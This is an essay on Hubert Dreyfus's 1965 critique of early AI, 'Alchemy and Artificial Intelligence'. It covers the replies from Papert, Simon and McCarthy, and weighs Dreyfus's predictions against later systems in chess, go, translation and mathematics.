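# Hubert Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" and the argument that early AI successes do not extrapolate

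## The 1965 paper and its evidence from stalled programs

Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* is a ninety-page paper on how far digital computers can go toward human intelligence. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, issued it in December 1965. Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed roughly ten years of work in artificial intelligence (AI) and found much the same history in most of its branches: an early success, confident forecasts, and then very little progress. He argued that the early successes therefore gave no reason to expect human-level results, and he likened the researchers to alchemists. According to Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, nobody had published a detailed critique of AI before.

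### The field and its forecasts

AI became a field under that name at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Most of its early researchers worked on what is now called symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit symbols by explicit rules. A symbolic chess program, for instance, stores the position as a list of symbols for pieces and squares, and its rules turn that list into other lists, one for each legal move. The rules respond only to the form of the symbols, so applying them requires no understanding of what the symbols mean.

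There are too many possible sequences of moves for a chess program to examine them all. A player typically has around thirty legal moves, so looking ahead two moves for each side means considering several hundred thousand positions. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that lets a program skip most of these possibilities, at the risk of missing a good one. For example, "ignore moves that give away the queen" is a decent heuristic, but it would make a program miss a win that depends on a queen sacrifice.

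Allen Newell, of RAND, and Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, specialized in heuristics. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, trace Newell's interest to the classes he took as a physics freshman with the mathematician George Polya. With J. C. Shaw, also of RAND, Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic, and then the General Problem Solver (GPS). GPS compared its current state with its goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference, a method called means-ends analysis. Pamela McCorduck, in *Allen Newell*, lists this among the heuristics they took from human problem solvers. They also meant the programs as psychology. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how a problem solver performs on a given task and explain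 which processes it uses.

Interest in the new methods spread quickly. In the summer of 1958 the Social Science Research Council held a training institute on them, with Shaw and MIT's Marvin Minsky on the staff. The council's report on the institute, *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, cautiously called the techniques "of unknown potential."

Simon was less careful. On November 14, 1957, at the banquet of an operations research meeting in Pittsburgh, he gave an address that he and Newell had written together, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He told the audience that the world already had machines "that think, that learn and that create," and he made four predictions for the next ten years:

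1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

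No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the forecasts almost at once. His *Letter to the Editor* in the same journal recommended a "Principle of Optimism" to would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958), in their own *Letter to the Editor*, took Bellman to be calling the forecasts incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge. When Dreyfus published the same complaint seven years later, he added a survey of AI work.

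### How RAND came to publish it

Dreyfus came to the subject through his students. By Brey's account, they told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge and perception he was teaching obsolete, and that Minsky's laboratory was on its way to a machine that could know and perceive. RAND hired him as a consultant through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its AI program, which meant the work of Newell and Simon. The paper grew out of an informal talk he gave at RAND in August 1964.

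Sixteen months passed between the talk and the publication. Brey dates the report to 1964 and writes that RAND released it the next year over Newell and Simon's objections. Dreyfus may have spent some of the sixteen months revising, since the bibliography includes an article from September 1964 and a book from 1965. Paul Armer, the RAND computer scientist who had hired Dreyfus, also held the paper back for a time before deciding that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it. Dreyfus had something to lose too, because he was still untenured, according to the Harvard Philosophy Department's *In Memoriam*.

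Although RAND's name is on the cover, a footnote on the first page attributes the views to Dreyfus alone. RAND (2001) describes its Papers in general as personal products of their authors, published without formal review.

### The record in four fields

Game playing had the best early results. Dreyfus reports that by 1955 Arthur Samuel's checkers program played "a fairly interesting game," and that an improved version that could learn later beat a former Connecticut champion. The program searched forward through the possible moves, without heuristics to prune the search, and scored the positions it reached. Because captures in checkers are compulsory and pieces block one another, a machine can search this way as many as twenty moves ahead.

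"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" uses chess as an example of early success followed by stalled progress. In 1956, a group at Los Alamos programmed a machine that beat a beginner on a reduced six-by-six board. The next year, the Bernstein program, running on an IBM 704, played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon described their own program, which still had bugs, as good in the opening. It went on to play five or six poor games, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

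Meanwhile chess programs gained a reputation that their play did not justify. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a New York symposium that chess machines could give the textbook replies to master play some way into the middle game. At the same symposium the philosopher Michael Scriven credited machines with "a good game." Dreyfus concluded that after nine years of effort the machines still played badly, though now on a large board instead of a small one. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves rated all three programs mediocre. Still, Dreyfus has little evidence for a complete standstill. He relies on a handful of games and dismisses a newer MIT program in half a sentence. Even Brey, whose portrait of Dreyfus is friendly, writes that chess programs improved almost every year after 1956.

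In problem solving, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's logic treatise *Principia Mathematica* in 1957. Two years later the General Problem Solver (GPS) solved the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. In a RAND memorandum of December 1962, Newell conceded that most of the problems of organizing such programs remained unsolved to some extent. Dreyfus found no later report of progress on them.

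Dreyfus also points out that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without any heuristics. He calls this the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem proving, and going from 38 theorems to 52 is progress, so the result is odd evidence for stagnation. It undermines Simon's belief that heuristics are the core of human problem solving and therefore the thing to build on, which is a narrower target than AI as a whole.

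W. Ross Ashby, a leading cybernetician, praised Herbert Gelernter's 1959 geometry program for finding a new proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice. The proof showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a theorem students of Euclid meet almost immediately. Dreyfus looked the proof up in a history of mathematics, which credits it to Pappus, around the year 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that few experts would still dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine had done so by the end of that period.

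Translation was the best-funded field and, in Dreyfus's words, "the most unequivocal failure." In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, which converted a text item by item from one language into another. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, but it produced no system for high-quality translation. Programs could not use context to choose the right equivalent for a word, or to choose one grammatical structure for a sentence that human readers find clear. Oettinger called the outlook "grim," and Harvard's Computation Laboratory dropped Russian to concentrate on English syntax.

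This is the strongest part of the record because it comes from people who did the work. One of them, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, explained that researchers had felt close to a working system because they had solved a large number of problems quickly. But those were the simplest problems, he said, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

Dreyfus admits that pattern recognition fits the story less neatly, because it had no easy early success followed by a slowdown. A group at Lincoln Laboratory had a program that transcribed hand-sent Morse code, and several programs could learn to recognize hand-printed letters. But Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser observed that a human programmer had to supply the features for the machine to look for. One program, by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler, did generate its own features, for a set of five letters. Forecasts slipped here too. In August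 1957 Edwin Reifler expected that in about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported an estimate that a reliable print reader was five years away, and in 1963 Oettinger could foresee machines handling only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript. Dreyfus thought this field mattered most, because progress in the other three depended on it.

Dreyfus draws from these cases what can be called the stagnation thesis, that by 1965 each main branch of AI had stalled after an early success. He insisted that he was measuring failure solely against the expectations of people in the field. That is a fair rule for a debate, but a missed forecast shows only that the forecaster was wrong. Showing that the work had slowed down requires some measure of results over time, and Dreyfus has something like this only for chess and perhaps translation.

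In a footnote, Dreyfus sets aside the special-purpose programs for motor design, assembly-line balancing and integration, partly because nobody had tested them against human professionals. That may be true, but a survey of whether a field has stalled should probably include results that are hard to classify. Papert, at MIT, rejected Dreyfus's thesis in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968).

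### From the slowdown to the continuum assumption

Suppose the record is right. The argument Dreyfus builds on it goes roughly like this:

1. Early success came on the easiest cases, such as checkers, elementary theorems and word-by-word translation.
2. To forecast human-level results from these, one has to assume that intelligent tasks differ only in degree of difficulty, so that progress on easy ones is progress toward hard ones. This is the continuum assumption.
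3. If the assumption were true, success should have carried over to harder cases, and researchers predicted that it would come faster and faster.
4. Achievement tailed off. That counts against the assumption, and the forecast has nothing else to stand on.

Researchers did hold the assumption. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought* with a "continuum of intelligence", with existing programs at the low end, and urged the field to keep working toward human-level intelligence. They took the idea of the continuum from Paul Armer, who had brought Dreyfus to RAND. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that "only moderate extrapolation is required" to get from existing programs to ones that could prove an important theorem or compose admired music.

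The argument is weakest in assuming that progress along a continuum would be steady. Dreyfus himself gives a counterexample. Speed is a continuum, yet each further gain takes more energy as one approaches the speed of light. A slowdown in AI might similarly mean that further gains are possible but increasingly difficult, or it might mean that there is a point past which the old methods don't work at all. Dreyfus presents almost exactly this choice to his readers, but they can't settle it from the results up to 1965, because either possibility would produce a slowdown.

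Checkers and chess are both finite games with exact rules, but possibilities multiply so much faster in chess that the method that works for checkers breaks down. This does suggest a break between easy and hard tasks, and Dreyfus says that the difference of degree becomes in practice a difference in kind. That is reasonable, but a faster machine or a better heuristic would move the point at which the method fails. To establish a fixed break, he needed to explain why hard tasks differ from easy ones. His explanation was that hard tasks require telling what is essential from what is not, which he thought digital computers could not do.

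These doubts do not undermine the modest part of the argument, which is that anyone who predicts success on a hard problem from success on an easy one needs a reason to think the two are alike. Saying that the work has only just started does not provide that reason.

### The tree and the quicksilver

The paper's two famous comparisons illustrate slightly different mistakes.

Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal." Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree had made "tangible progress" toward flying to the moon. Each branch does bring the climber closer, but the tree has a top, and no improvement in climbing will get him to the moon. Dreyfus had in mind programs like Baseball, which answered questions in a drastically restricted vocabulary and which enthusiasts had presented as an important first step toward understanding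 comprehension. According to the Harvard Philosophy Department, he credited a similar quip to his brother Stuart in a later paper.

The alchemists distilled quicksilver, or mercury, from "what seemed to be dirt," and this encouraged them through several hundred years of trying to turn lead into gold. The dirt was ore, and heating it released mercury it already contained. Making gold out of lead means changing one element into another, which no chemical process can do, so distilling mercury was not partial progress toward making gold. If AI is like that, then looking words up in a mechanical dictionary isn't partial progress toward understanding, either.

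In a footnote, Dreyfus uses the alchemy comparison to parody a passage by Feigenbaum and Feldman, who had written that no evidence, argument or theorem demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle" on the way to human intelligence. He rewrites it as a fifteenth-century exhortation, with Paracelsus (who actually worked in the sixteenth century) in place of Armer, base metals in place of programs, and the philosopher's stone as the milestone. The parody works because the original reasoning would justify pursuing any goal that nobody has proved impossible. But it does not show that AI resembles alchemy, since one could write the same parody of a young science that went on to succeed.

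The paper's last sentence changes how the title reads. Dreyfus writes that we did eventually get gold from lead, and have touched the moon (in 1965 that meant unmanned probes), but only after people abandoned the alchemic level for chemistry and the still deeper level of the nucleus. He objects to the level at which researchers were attacking the problem but does not reject their goal. He expected intelligent machines, if they came, to be nondigital, with the human brain as the only existing prototype. For the short run, he recommended that people and digital computers cooperate. He thought a chess player who spotted the interesting part of the board and let a machine work through the variations would be a formidable opponent.

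### Three conclusions of rising strength

How bad is the outlook, then, for AI on digital computers? Dreyfus gives three answers.

The mildest claim is that there is no reason to expect continuing progress. Dreyfus thought that researchers' confidence rested on the associationist assumption, the belief that all thinking can be broken down into simple, discrete, determinate steps. He thought nobody had given good grounds for this assumption, but he added that nobody had shown progress to be impossible.

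On page 64, Dreyfus writes that the slowdown suggests the boundary "may be near," and that only experiment can tell how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics will push the frontier. Twenty pages later, he makes the stronger claim that the difficulties suggest "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion." The pages between contain philosophical argument but no new results.

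The strongest claim in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" is that AI faces a boundary in principle, "near or far off," because people use kinds of information that nobody can give to a digital computer.

The record of stalled programs supports the mildest conclusion if it means that early successes are poor evidence of later ones. Researchers had extrapolated from such successes, and the predictions whose deadlines had passed were verifiably wrong. The conclusion goes too far if it means that there was no reason at all to expect progress. Samuel's and Wang's programs were reasons to expect more from similar methods, and Dreyfus himself expected progress on simple formal problems.

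The record of stalled programs is at most a hint that a limit is near. It covers only ten years, and a stall looks the same whether the obstacle is permanent or the next machine will overcome it. Armer had already written that even if an upper bound exists, there is no evidence that it is close to the machines of the time. Dreyfus quotes this and responds by citing "current difficulties," which refers to the same slowdown.

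The record of stalled programs cannot establish a boundary in principle, because no list of failed programs can show that every possible program would fail. Dreyfus knew this, and he grants that, as far as the processing goes, "there is no way to fix a limit" on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results. He bases the claim instead on the information that people draw on in everyday life, such as the context that tells a reader which meaning of a word is intended.

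## The replies of Newell, Simon and Papert, and the chess match

Most of the first reactions from AI researchers were personal. Dreyfus had already clashed with Simon in his first publication on AI, a half-page objection to a talk Simon gave in the spring of 1961. Simon was angry that RAND had sponsored the 1965 paper. "What I resent about this was the RAND name attached to that garbage," he said, and he accused Dreyfus of playing politics to get it. His complaint was about the prestige RAND's name gave the paper and had no bearing on whether the programs had stalled.

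McCorduck devotes a chapter of *Machines Who Think*, "L'Affaire Dreyfus," to the quarrel, and argues that Dreyfus's derisiveness put off the people he might have enlightened. Dreyfus recalled that his MIT colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him.

Newell wrote about the dispute more calmly. In an early-1980s history of the field's controversies, he took Dreyfus's central objection to be that nobody can break the context of human action into discrete elements. He called this a nonissue for AI and said the published replies to Dreyfus had not addressed it.

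The fullest early reply seems to be Seymour Papert's MIT memo of January 1968, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies." It is an unfinished draft, with "not for distribution" above its chapters and three appendices still "to come." Papert is very rude, writing that Dreyfus's facts are "almost always wrong" and comparing his conclusions to those of a maiden Aunt Agatha. But he goes through Dreyfus's examples one at a time, so readers can check what he says.

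### The match

In June 1966, *The New Yorker* repeated Dreyfus's story about the ten-year-old who beat a chess program. Papert then arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won. SIGART, the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group, printed the game beside a line from the 1965 paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess."

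Dreyfus protested that his line about chess programs described those of 1965 and was not a forecast. Simon answered that people bitten by "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back, and suggested that Dreyfus start by recovering his sense of humor. Dreyfus was right on the narrow point, since a later game cannot refute a claim about the programs of 1965. Papert himself noticed that "no program can" might mean either that no such program exists or that none is possible.

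A single game is also a poor measure of playing strength, because the result depends on how good the human is, and either of two similar players can win. The game did prove that by 1967 at least one program on a digital computer could beat an adult who knew chess. This matters because Dreyfus had placed chess among the activities in which "significant developments" would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, and had said that "the boundary is near."

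Papert asks whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If Dreyfus says no, because the program is not world champion and does not think like a person, then the "near" boundary may lie beyond the play of most humans, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. If he says yes, then his way of locating the boundary failed on the example he discussed at greatest length, and nobody can tell where else it fails.

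Dreyfus could partly answer this dilemma. He had left it to experiment to determine how far faster machines would push the frontier, so he could treat Mac Hack as one more advance. But he could not then also claim that the boundary was near. The dilemma does not affect his claim that a boundary exists in principle.

### Old programs, bugs and the wrong algorithm

Papert complains that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology that reprinted the field's earliest papers. This is a serious problem for the stagnation thesis, because examples drawn from a book of first results will show early successes and little later progress even if the field had kept advancing. The complaint has less force for translation, where Dreyfus relied on the researchers' own verdicts.

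Papert lists people working within ten miles of Dreyfus whose work Dreyfus had ignored in his paper. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English. Thomas Evans's program answered geometric-analogy questions of the kind found in intelligence tests. It described the figures and looked for the answer whose transformation best matched the given one. Adolfo Guzman's program separated a line drawing into solid objects. It combined clues such as T-shaped junctions, each ambiguous on its own, into an interpretation of the whole scene.

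These programs handled some ambiguity, which Dreyfus had thought a digital computer could not tolerate. But they were narrow: Bobrow's program could interpret a story because it was written to treat every story as a description of an algebraic relationship. The programs are good evidence that work had continued, but weaker evidence that it was leading toward ordinary conversation.

Papert's second group of objections concerns what can be concluded from a program's failure. He argues that the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs, and that Greenblatt's may have been the first with few enough bugs to show its real ability. He adds that the computers were tiny, and that a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage a task that was beyond them. Papert goes too far in saying that Dreyfus never considered capacity, since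 Dreyfus did remark on faster machines. But the failure of a buggy program on a small computer is very weak evidence about every possible digital computer. It is equally weak evidence that a debugged program would succeed, and the optimists had little other evidence until Greenblatt's program played.

Dreyfus often argued that a computer could not do something because the obvious method would fail. Papert calls this the "unthinkable fallacy." For instance, Dreyfus worried that a computer would take too long to search enormous lists. But people can find a number in a telephone directory without reading from the first page, because the names are in alphabetical order. Programmers also had other methods, such as hash coding, which uses the name to calculate where to look for the entry.

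The same mistake appears in Dreyfus's argument about context. He wrote that each word's meaning depends on the context and the context depends on the words, so a computer that needs determinate data would go round in a circle. Papert answers with two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither equation determines x or y by itself, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1, so mutual dependence is not an obstacle in principle. But someone has already written down these equations, while nobody knows in advance what the unknowns in a Russian sentence are or how they constrain each other. Papert admits that resolving ambiguity is a serious practical problem. He refutes Dreyfus's reason for thinking it insoluble, but doesn't show how to solve it.

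### What outsiders see, and what people miss

Dreyfus reported that a computer with an electronic eye and a mechanical hand took minutes to pick up a block, and concluded that robot ping-pong was not very promising. Papert replied that the ping-pong project had begun as his own joke, and that the researchers had chosen a slow eye because they could direct it to any point in the scene and it made programs easy to change. They cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press, and the same robot caught a ball thrown to it.

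Papert draws a general lesson from aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole airplanes, whereas a later contributor might be a metallurgist who could not build one. An outsider who expects a new flying machine from every paper will think the field has stalled. Papert argues that AI researchers had likewise moved from complete demonstrations to technical problems. The warning is fair, but specialists also write technical papers in fields that are making no progress, and the metallurgists had airplanes that flew. To make his case, Papert needs evidence that the programs perform well, and the chess result is the best he has.

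Papert also objects to the standard that Dreyfus set for machines. In Dreyfus's example of betting on a horse race, a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner. A machine that left out such factors to finish its calculation would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replies that any other human would too, since people often miss relevant facts and only a superhuman bettor never would.

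This defeats any argument that a machine cannot be intelligent because it would sometimes fail. Dreyfus could still argue that people seem to notice what matters often enough to manage daily life, while the programs of the 1960s did not, but that comparison should be made by experiment.

### Looking twenty moves ahead

Dreyfus had to explain why computers played checkers well and chess badly. Part of his explanation was that in checkers "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves." Huston Smith, a philosopher at MIT, repeated the claim in a manuscript. A short calculation shows that it is wrong.

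With about seven legal moves in each position, looking one move ahead means considering seven positions, two moves ahead 7 × 7 = 49, and twenty moves ahead 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶. At a million positions a second, a computer would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. Papert generously assumed only five moves per position, which still gives about three years. He overstated the case when he said that even three moves per position would be enough to show the impossibility, because 3²⁰ is about 3.5 billion, which takes an hour at that speed.

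However, a program does not have to examine every position to get the result of a full search. Suppose it has found a move that at worst keeps the game level. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that wins a piece for the opponent. It can drop the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies, because that move is already worse than the first. This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Unlike a heuristic, it cannot miss a better move within the depth of the search.

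The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it always tries the best one first, it needs to examine only about 2 × 7¹⁰ final positions, or 565 million. At a million positions a second, that would take nine and a half minutes instead of 2,500 years. No real program orders moves that well, and that speed was a generous assumption for the 1960s. Even so, Papert's calculation disproves only the claim that a machine could explore all possibilities. It does not show that a machine could never get the benefit of looking twenty moves ahead.

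In the same best case, a chess search with thirty legal moves per position takes about 37 years. Chess is therefore around two million times harder to search than checkers at this depth. But this is a difference in quantity, which better hardware and programs can reduce, and Dreyfus wanted it to separate two kinds of intelligent activity.

### Four barriers

If a program fails, what stopped it? Papert distinguishes four kinds of barrier:

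- Turing barriers are absolute. No finite machine can do certain things, such as decide for every formula of predicate logic whether it is valid.
- Theory barriers come from the current state of knowledge. The machine could do the task, but nobody yet knows how to program it.
- Economic barriers are a lack of money, for example for a hundred man-years of programming or a much larger memory.
- People barriers are a shortage of talented people who know the subject and want to work on it.

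Papert thought that Dreyfus had mistaken the other barriers for a Turing barrier. Papert believed that intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge and from operations on that knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be large. One programmer with limited time on an IBM 7094 should not expect to build it. The main obstacles would then be money and people.

The distinction is useful, but Papert's choice among the four is less convincing. He says that every experiment Dreyfus discussed involved far less programming effort than a large time-sharing system, yet the clearest failure Dreyfus discussed was machine translation, the best-funded field. Machine translation seems to have lacked theory more than money. An optimist can also blame any failed program on its budget unless he says beforehand how much money would be enough.

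### Did Simon overstate his results?

Dreyfus accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of having "kept silent" while their chess program was losing, and accused Simon of publishing an article in 1962 that gave the impression that his chess prediction had almost come true.

Papert read the article and found that it described an experiment in which human subjects followed a set of rules to find mating combinations, not a chess-playing computer. Simon called the rules a "program" by analogy. Dreyfus also complained that Simon mentioned but did not emphasize that the rules depended on continuing checks. Papert counted four mentions of this in the article. In an article dated February 1963, four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon rated existing chess programs as mediocre. Dreyfus quotes that verdict a few pages after accusing them of concealment.

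On this evidence, the charge against Simon fails. The delay in publishing the disappointing result was still a fault, but a much smaller one than misreporting it would have been.

Papert also says that Dreyfus cut quotations short. Dreyfus quoted Norbert Wiener's remark about textbook replies but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener says that when chess machines go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities." The missing sentence considerably changes the impression the remark gives.

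When Dreyfus quoted W. Ross Ashby's praise of the isosceles-triangle proof, he left out a sentence in which Ashby called the proof so simple that it takes about three lines, so Ashby was hardly presenting it as a difficult theorem. But Ashby did think the proof settled whether a machine can produce something new, and Dreyfus was right that the proof was old.

Both of them were wrong about where the proof came from. According to Papert, Minsky proposed some rules for proving geometry theorems at the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, and people tried them by hand before anyone had written a program. For a triangle ABC in which AB equals AC, the rules suggested comparing the triangle with itself read as ACB. The two readings are congruent because AB equals AC and the angle at A is shared, so the angles at B and C are equal. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" became "a computer invented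 an elegant new proof." Herbert Gelernter, whose program got the credit, never mentioned this theorem and reported harder ones.

Papert tells this story to embarrass Dreyfus, but it also supports him, because an exaggerated account of a machine's achievement had circulated for years and a prominent scientist had believed it. The leaders of the field also used grand language. In 1983 an article in The New York Review of Books still used Simon and Newell's old line about machines that think as its one example of computer scientists' boasting.

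### The book and its reviewers

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) answered the complaint that his evidence was old by adding a second period to his survey, from 1962 to 1967, which includes Evans's analogy program. In the acknowledgements he thanked Papert as one of several readers without whom the book would have appeared sooner and been "easier to dismiss." Anthony Oettinger, the translation researcher, wrote in the preface that AI researchers should correct Dreyfus gently where he was wrong, whereas earlier they had "simply shouted loud." He added that new evidence might some day confirm or destroy either side's position.

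Few AI researchers answered the book. The philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed it in The New York Review of Books and found the historical part stale. He wrote that hearing again about the ten-year-old of 1960 was not very interesting, and was less interesting than Mac Hack's victory, which Dreyfus had admitted "a trifle gracelessly." AI had meanwhile become more cautious and varied.

Williams thought the philosophical arguments mattered more but did not settle the issue. Dreyfus held that people solve problems by telling the essential from the inessential, and that computers cannot do this. Williams pointed out that telling the two apart is part of solving a complex problem, so saying that a machine can't do it restates the conclusion without giving a reason for it. People may have the experience of suddenly seeing a problem's structure, and perhaps no machine does, but Dreyfus had not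 shown that a machine needs such experiences. He also had not shown that human abilities come only as a whole, so a program might reproduce some part of human intelligence, or the intelligence of a simpler animal.

Dreyfus replied in a letter to the same magazine. He granted that a catalogue of failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible, but said that optimists like Williams had to show how a computer could either ignore the human context or have it programmed in. That is a reasonable demand on anyone who predicts success, but Williams had said only that the question was open, which Dreyfus's title denied.

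John McCarthy, another founder of AI, gave a similar answer to a later text by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, accepts their history as approximately correct but says they left out his own research program. In 1958 he had proposed using logic to give computers common sense. He thought this looked difficult even then, so he had always expected AI to be a hard scientific problem.

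McCarthy agreed that the problem of common-sense knowledge was still unsolved, but said "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable." Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, and one important idea for attacking it, non-monotonic reasoning, appeared only in the late 1970s. Unlike ordinary logic, non-monotonic reasoning allows new information to cancel a conclusion. For example, a program can conclude that a bird flies, then withdraw that conclusion when told the bird is a penguin.

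The brothers had also argued that people recognize similar patterns directly, without comparing lists of features. McCarthy replied that people observe very little of what their brains do. If someone notices no intermediate steps, that doesn't prove there aren't any.

McCarthy's reply is a good answer to a claim of impossibility. It is less useful for predicting when success will come, because "science takes a long time" applies equally to a problem that will take another fifty years and one that nobody will ever solve.

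By the third edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus had changed his claim. He said outright that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, and called it a degenerating research program, a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Such a program gets impressive results in a limited domain, but then its methods keep failing on important problems. Researchers leave once they have a better alternative, which Dreyfus thought was neural networks, because these learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

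This claim is easier to defend than the 1965 version because it compares two approaches and does not need a fixed boundary. It is also a smaller claim, since in 1965 Dreyfus had doubted what any digital computer could do, and the neural networks he now welcomed ran as simulations on digital computers.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published five reviews of this edition and a response from Dreyfus, under the title *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1996). Strom and Darden (1996), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?*, and McCarthy both addressed the new charge directly. McCarthy defended only the part of symbolic AI based on logic. He doubted that Dreyfus could know whether that part was making progress, since Dreyfus did not claim to have read much of the recent literature. Papert had made nearly the same complaint in 1968. Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied?*,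 was more favorable. He accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions as valid but found three essential faults in the book.

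## How the predictions turned out, and the argument in disputes over AI timelines

In May 1997, a year after those reviews appeared, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Two of his other forecasts for 1967 also failed. No computer had discovered an important theorem by then, and most theories in psychology still don't take the form of programs. His forecast about music is hard to judge because it depends on which critics count.

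Dreyfus gave no dates, so his predictions have to be judged by what digital computers later did in the activities he thought unsuitable for them. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas and thought digital computers could handle two of them, simple association (Area I) and simple formal problems such as checkers (Area III). He expected them to manage very little of complex formal problems such as chess (Area IV), and none of the non-formal activities, such as using ordinary language (Area II). His table of the kinds of program suited to each area lists "None" for Area II.

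### Chess and go

Dreyfus thought that the circularity he saw in language would also limit heuristic chess programs. To score a position, such a program needs a definition of "danger," but whether a piece is in danger and whether there is a forced mate can each depend on the other. He argued that the program would play crudely with a crude definition and go into a loop with a sufficiently refined one.

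Deep Blue scored positions with a fixed formula, but it also searched ahead, examining about 200 million positions a second, and so could find many of the dangers that the formula missed. Chess therefore counts against Dreyfus even if he was criticizing only programs with hand-written rules, because Deep Blue was one of those.

Dreyfus put go in the same area as chess, though it has many more legal moves per position. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks to propose promising moves and estimate who was winning, and a search to work out the variations. Dreyfus's table lists "global intuition and detailed counting out" as the right procedure for chess and go, which describes AlphaGo fairly well. He was right about what go requires, but he mistakenly thought that a digital computer couldn't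 do it.

### Theorems, translation and patterns

Dreyfus expected programs to do well in branches of mathematics where a mechanical procedure can settle every statement. He thought proofs in other branches would require intuition as well as calculation. In 1996 William McCune's EQP, a symbolic program, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s.

Much bigger results came in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work,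 which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute matters here because Simon had predicted that a computer would discover a theorem as well as prove it. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Dreyfus's limit on mathematics has not held, whoever deserves the credit for Navier–Stokes.

Translation belonged to Area II. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists it among the things that turned out to be relatively easy for machines, though Mitchell, a computer scientist, is not an optimist about AI. The programs that achieved this were neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, without a dictionary or grammar rules. Dreyfus had partly anticipated this solution. *Alchemy and AI*, a set of teaching slides (Wollowski, 2024), quotes his remark that the only way to make a computer translate might be "to program it to learn about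 the world." Wollowski thinks that the makers of ChatGPT did this by training it on public writing.

In the same slides, Wollowski goes through Dreyfus's requirements for pattern recognition. A system must handle patterns that are skewed, incomplete or obscured by noise, take account of context, and tell essential features from inessential ones. Wollowski finds that neural networks meet all these requirements. For the last one, he argues mostly from results, saying that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that also plays chess, is so good that it must have learned the difference.

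Dreyfus was wrong about whether digital computers could recognize varied patterns, but their success didn't prove that they picked out the features that matter. Mitchell describes networks that learned shortcuts, meaning statistical associations that give the correct answer for the wrong reason. Changes that no person would notice could also make a network misclassify an image.

### Ill-structured work

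Simon had also predicted that machines would take over more and more "ill-structured" problems, in which nobody has specified in advance which facts matter. Dreyfus replied that the whole project seemed to reach "its absolute limit" with such problems.

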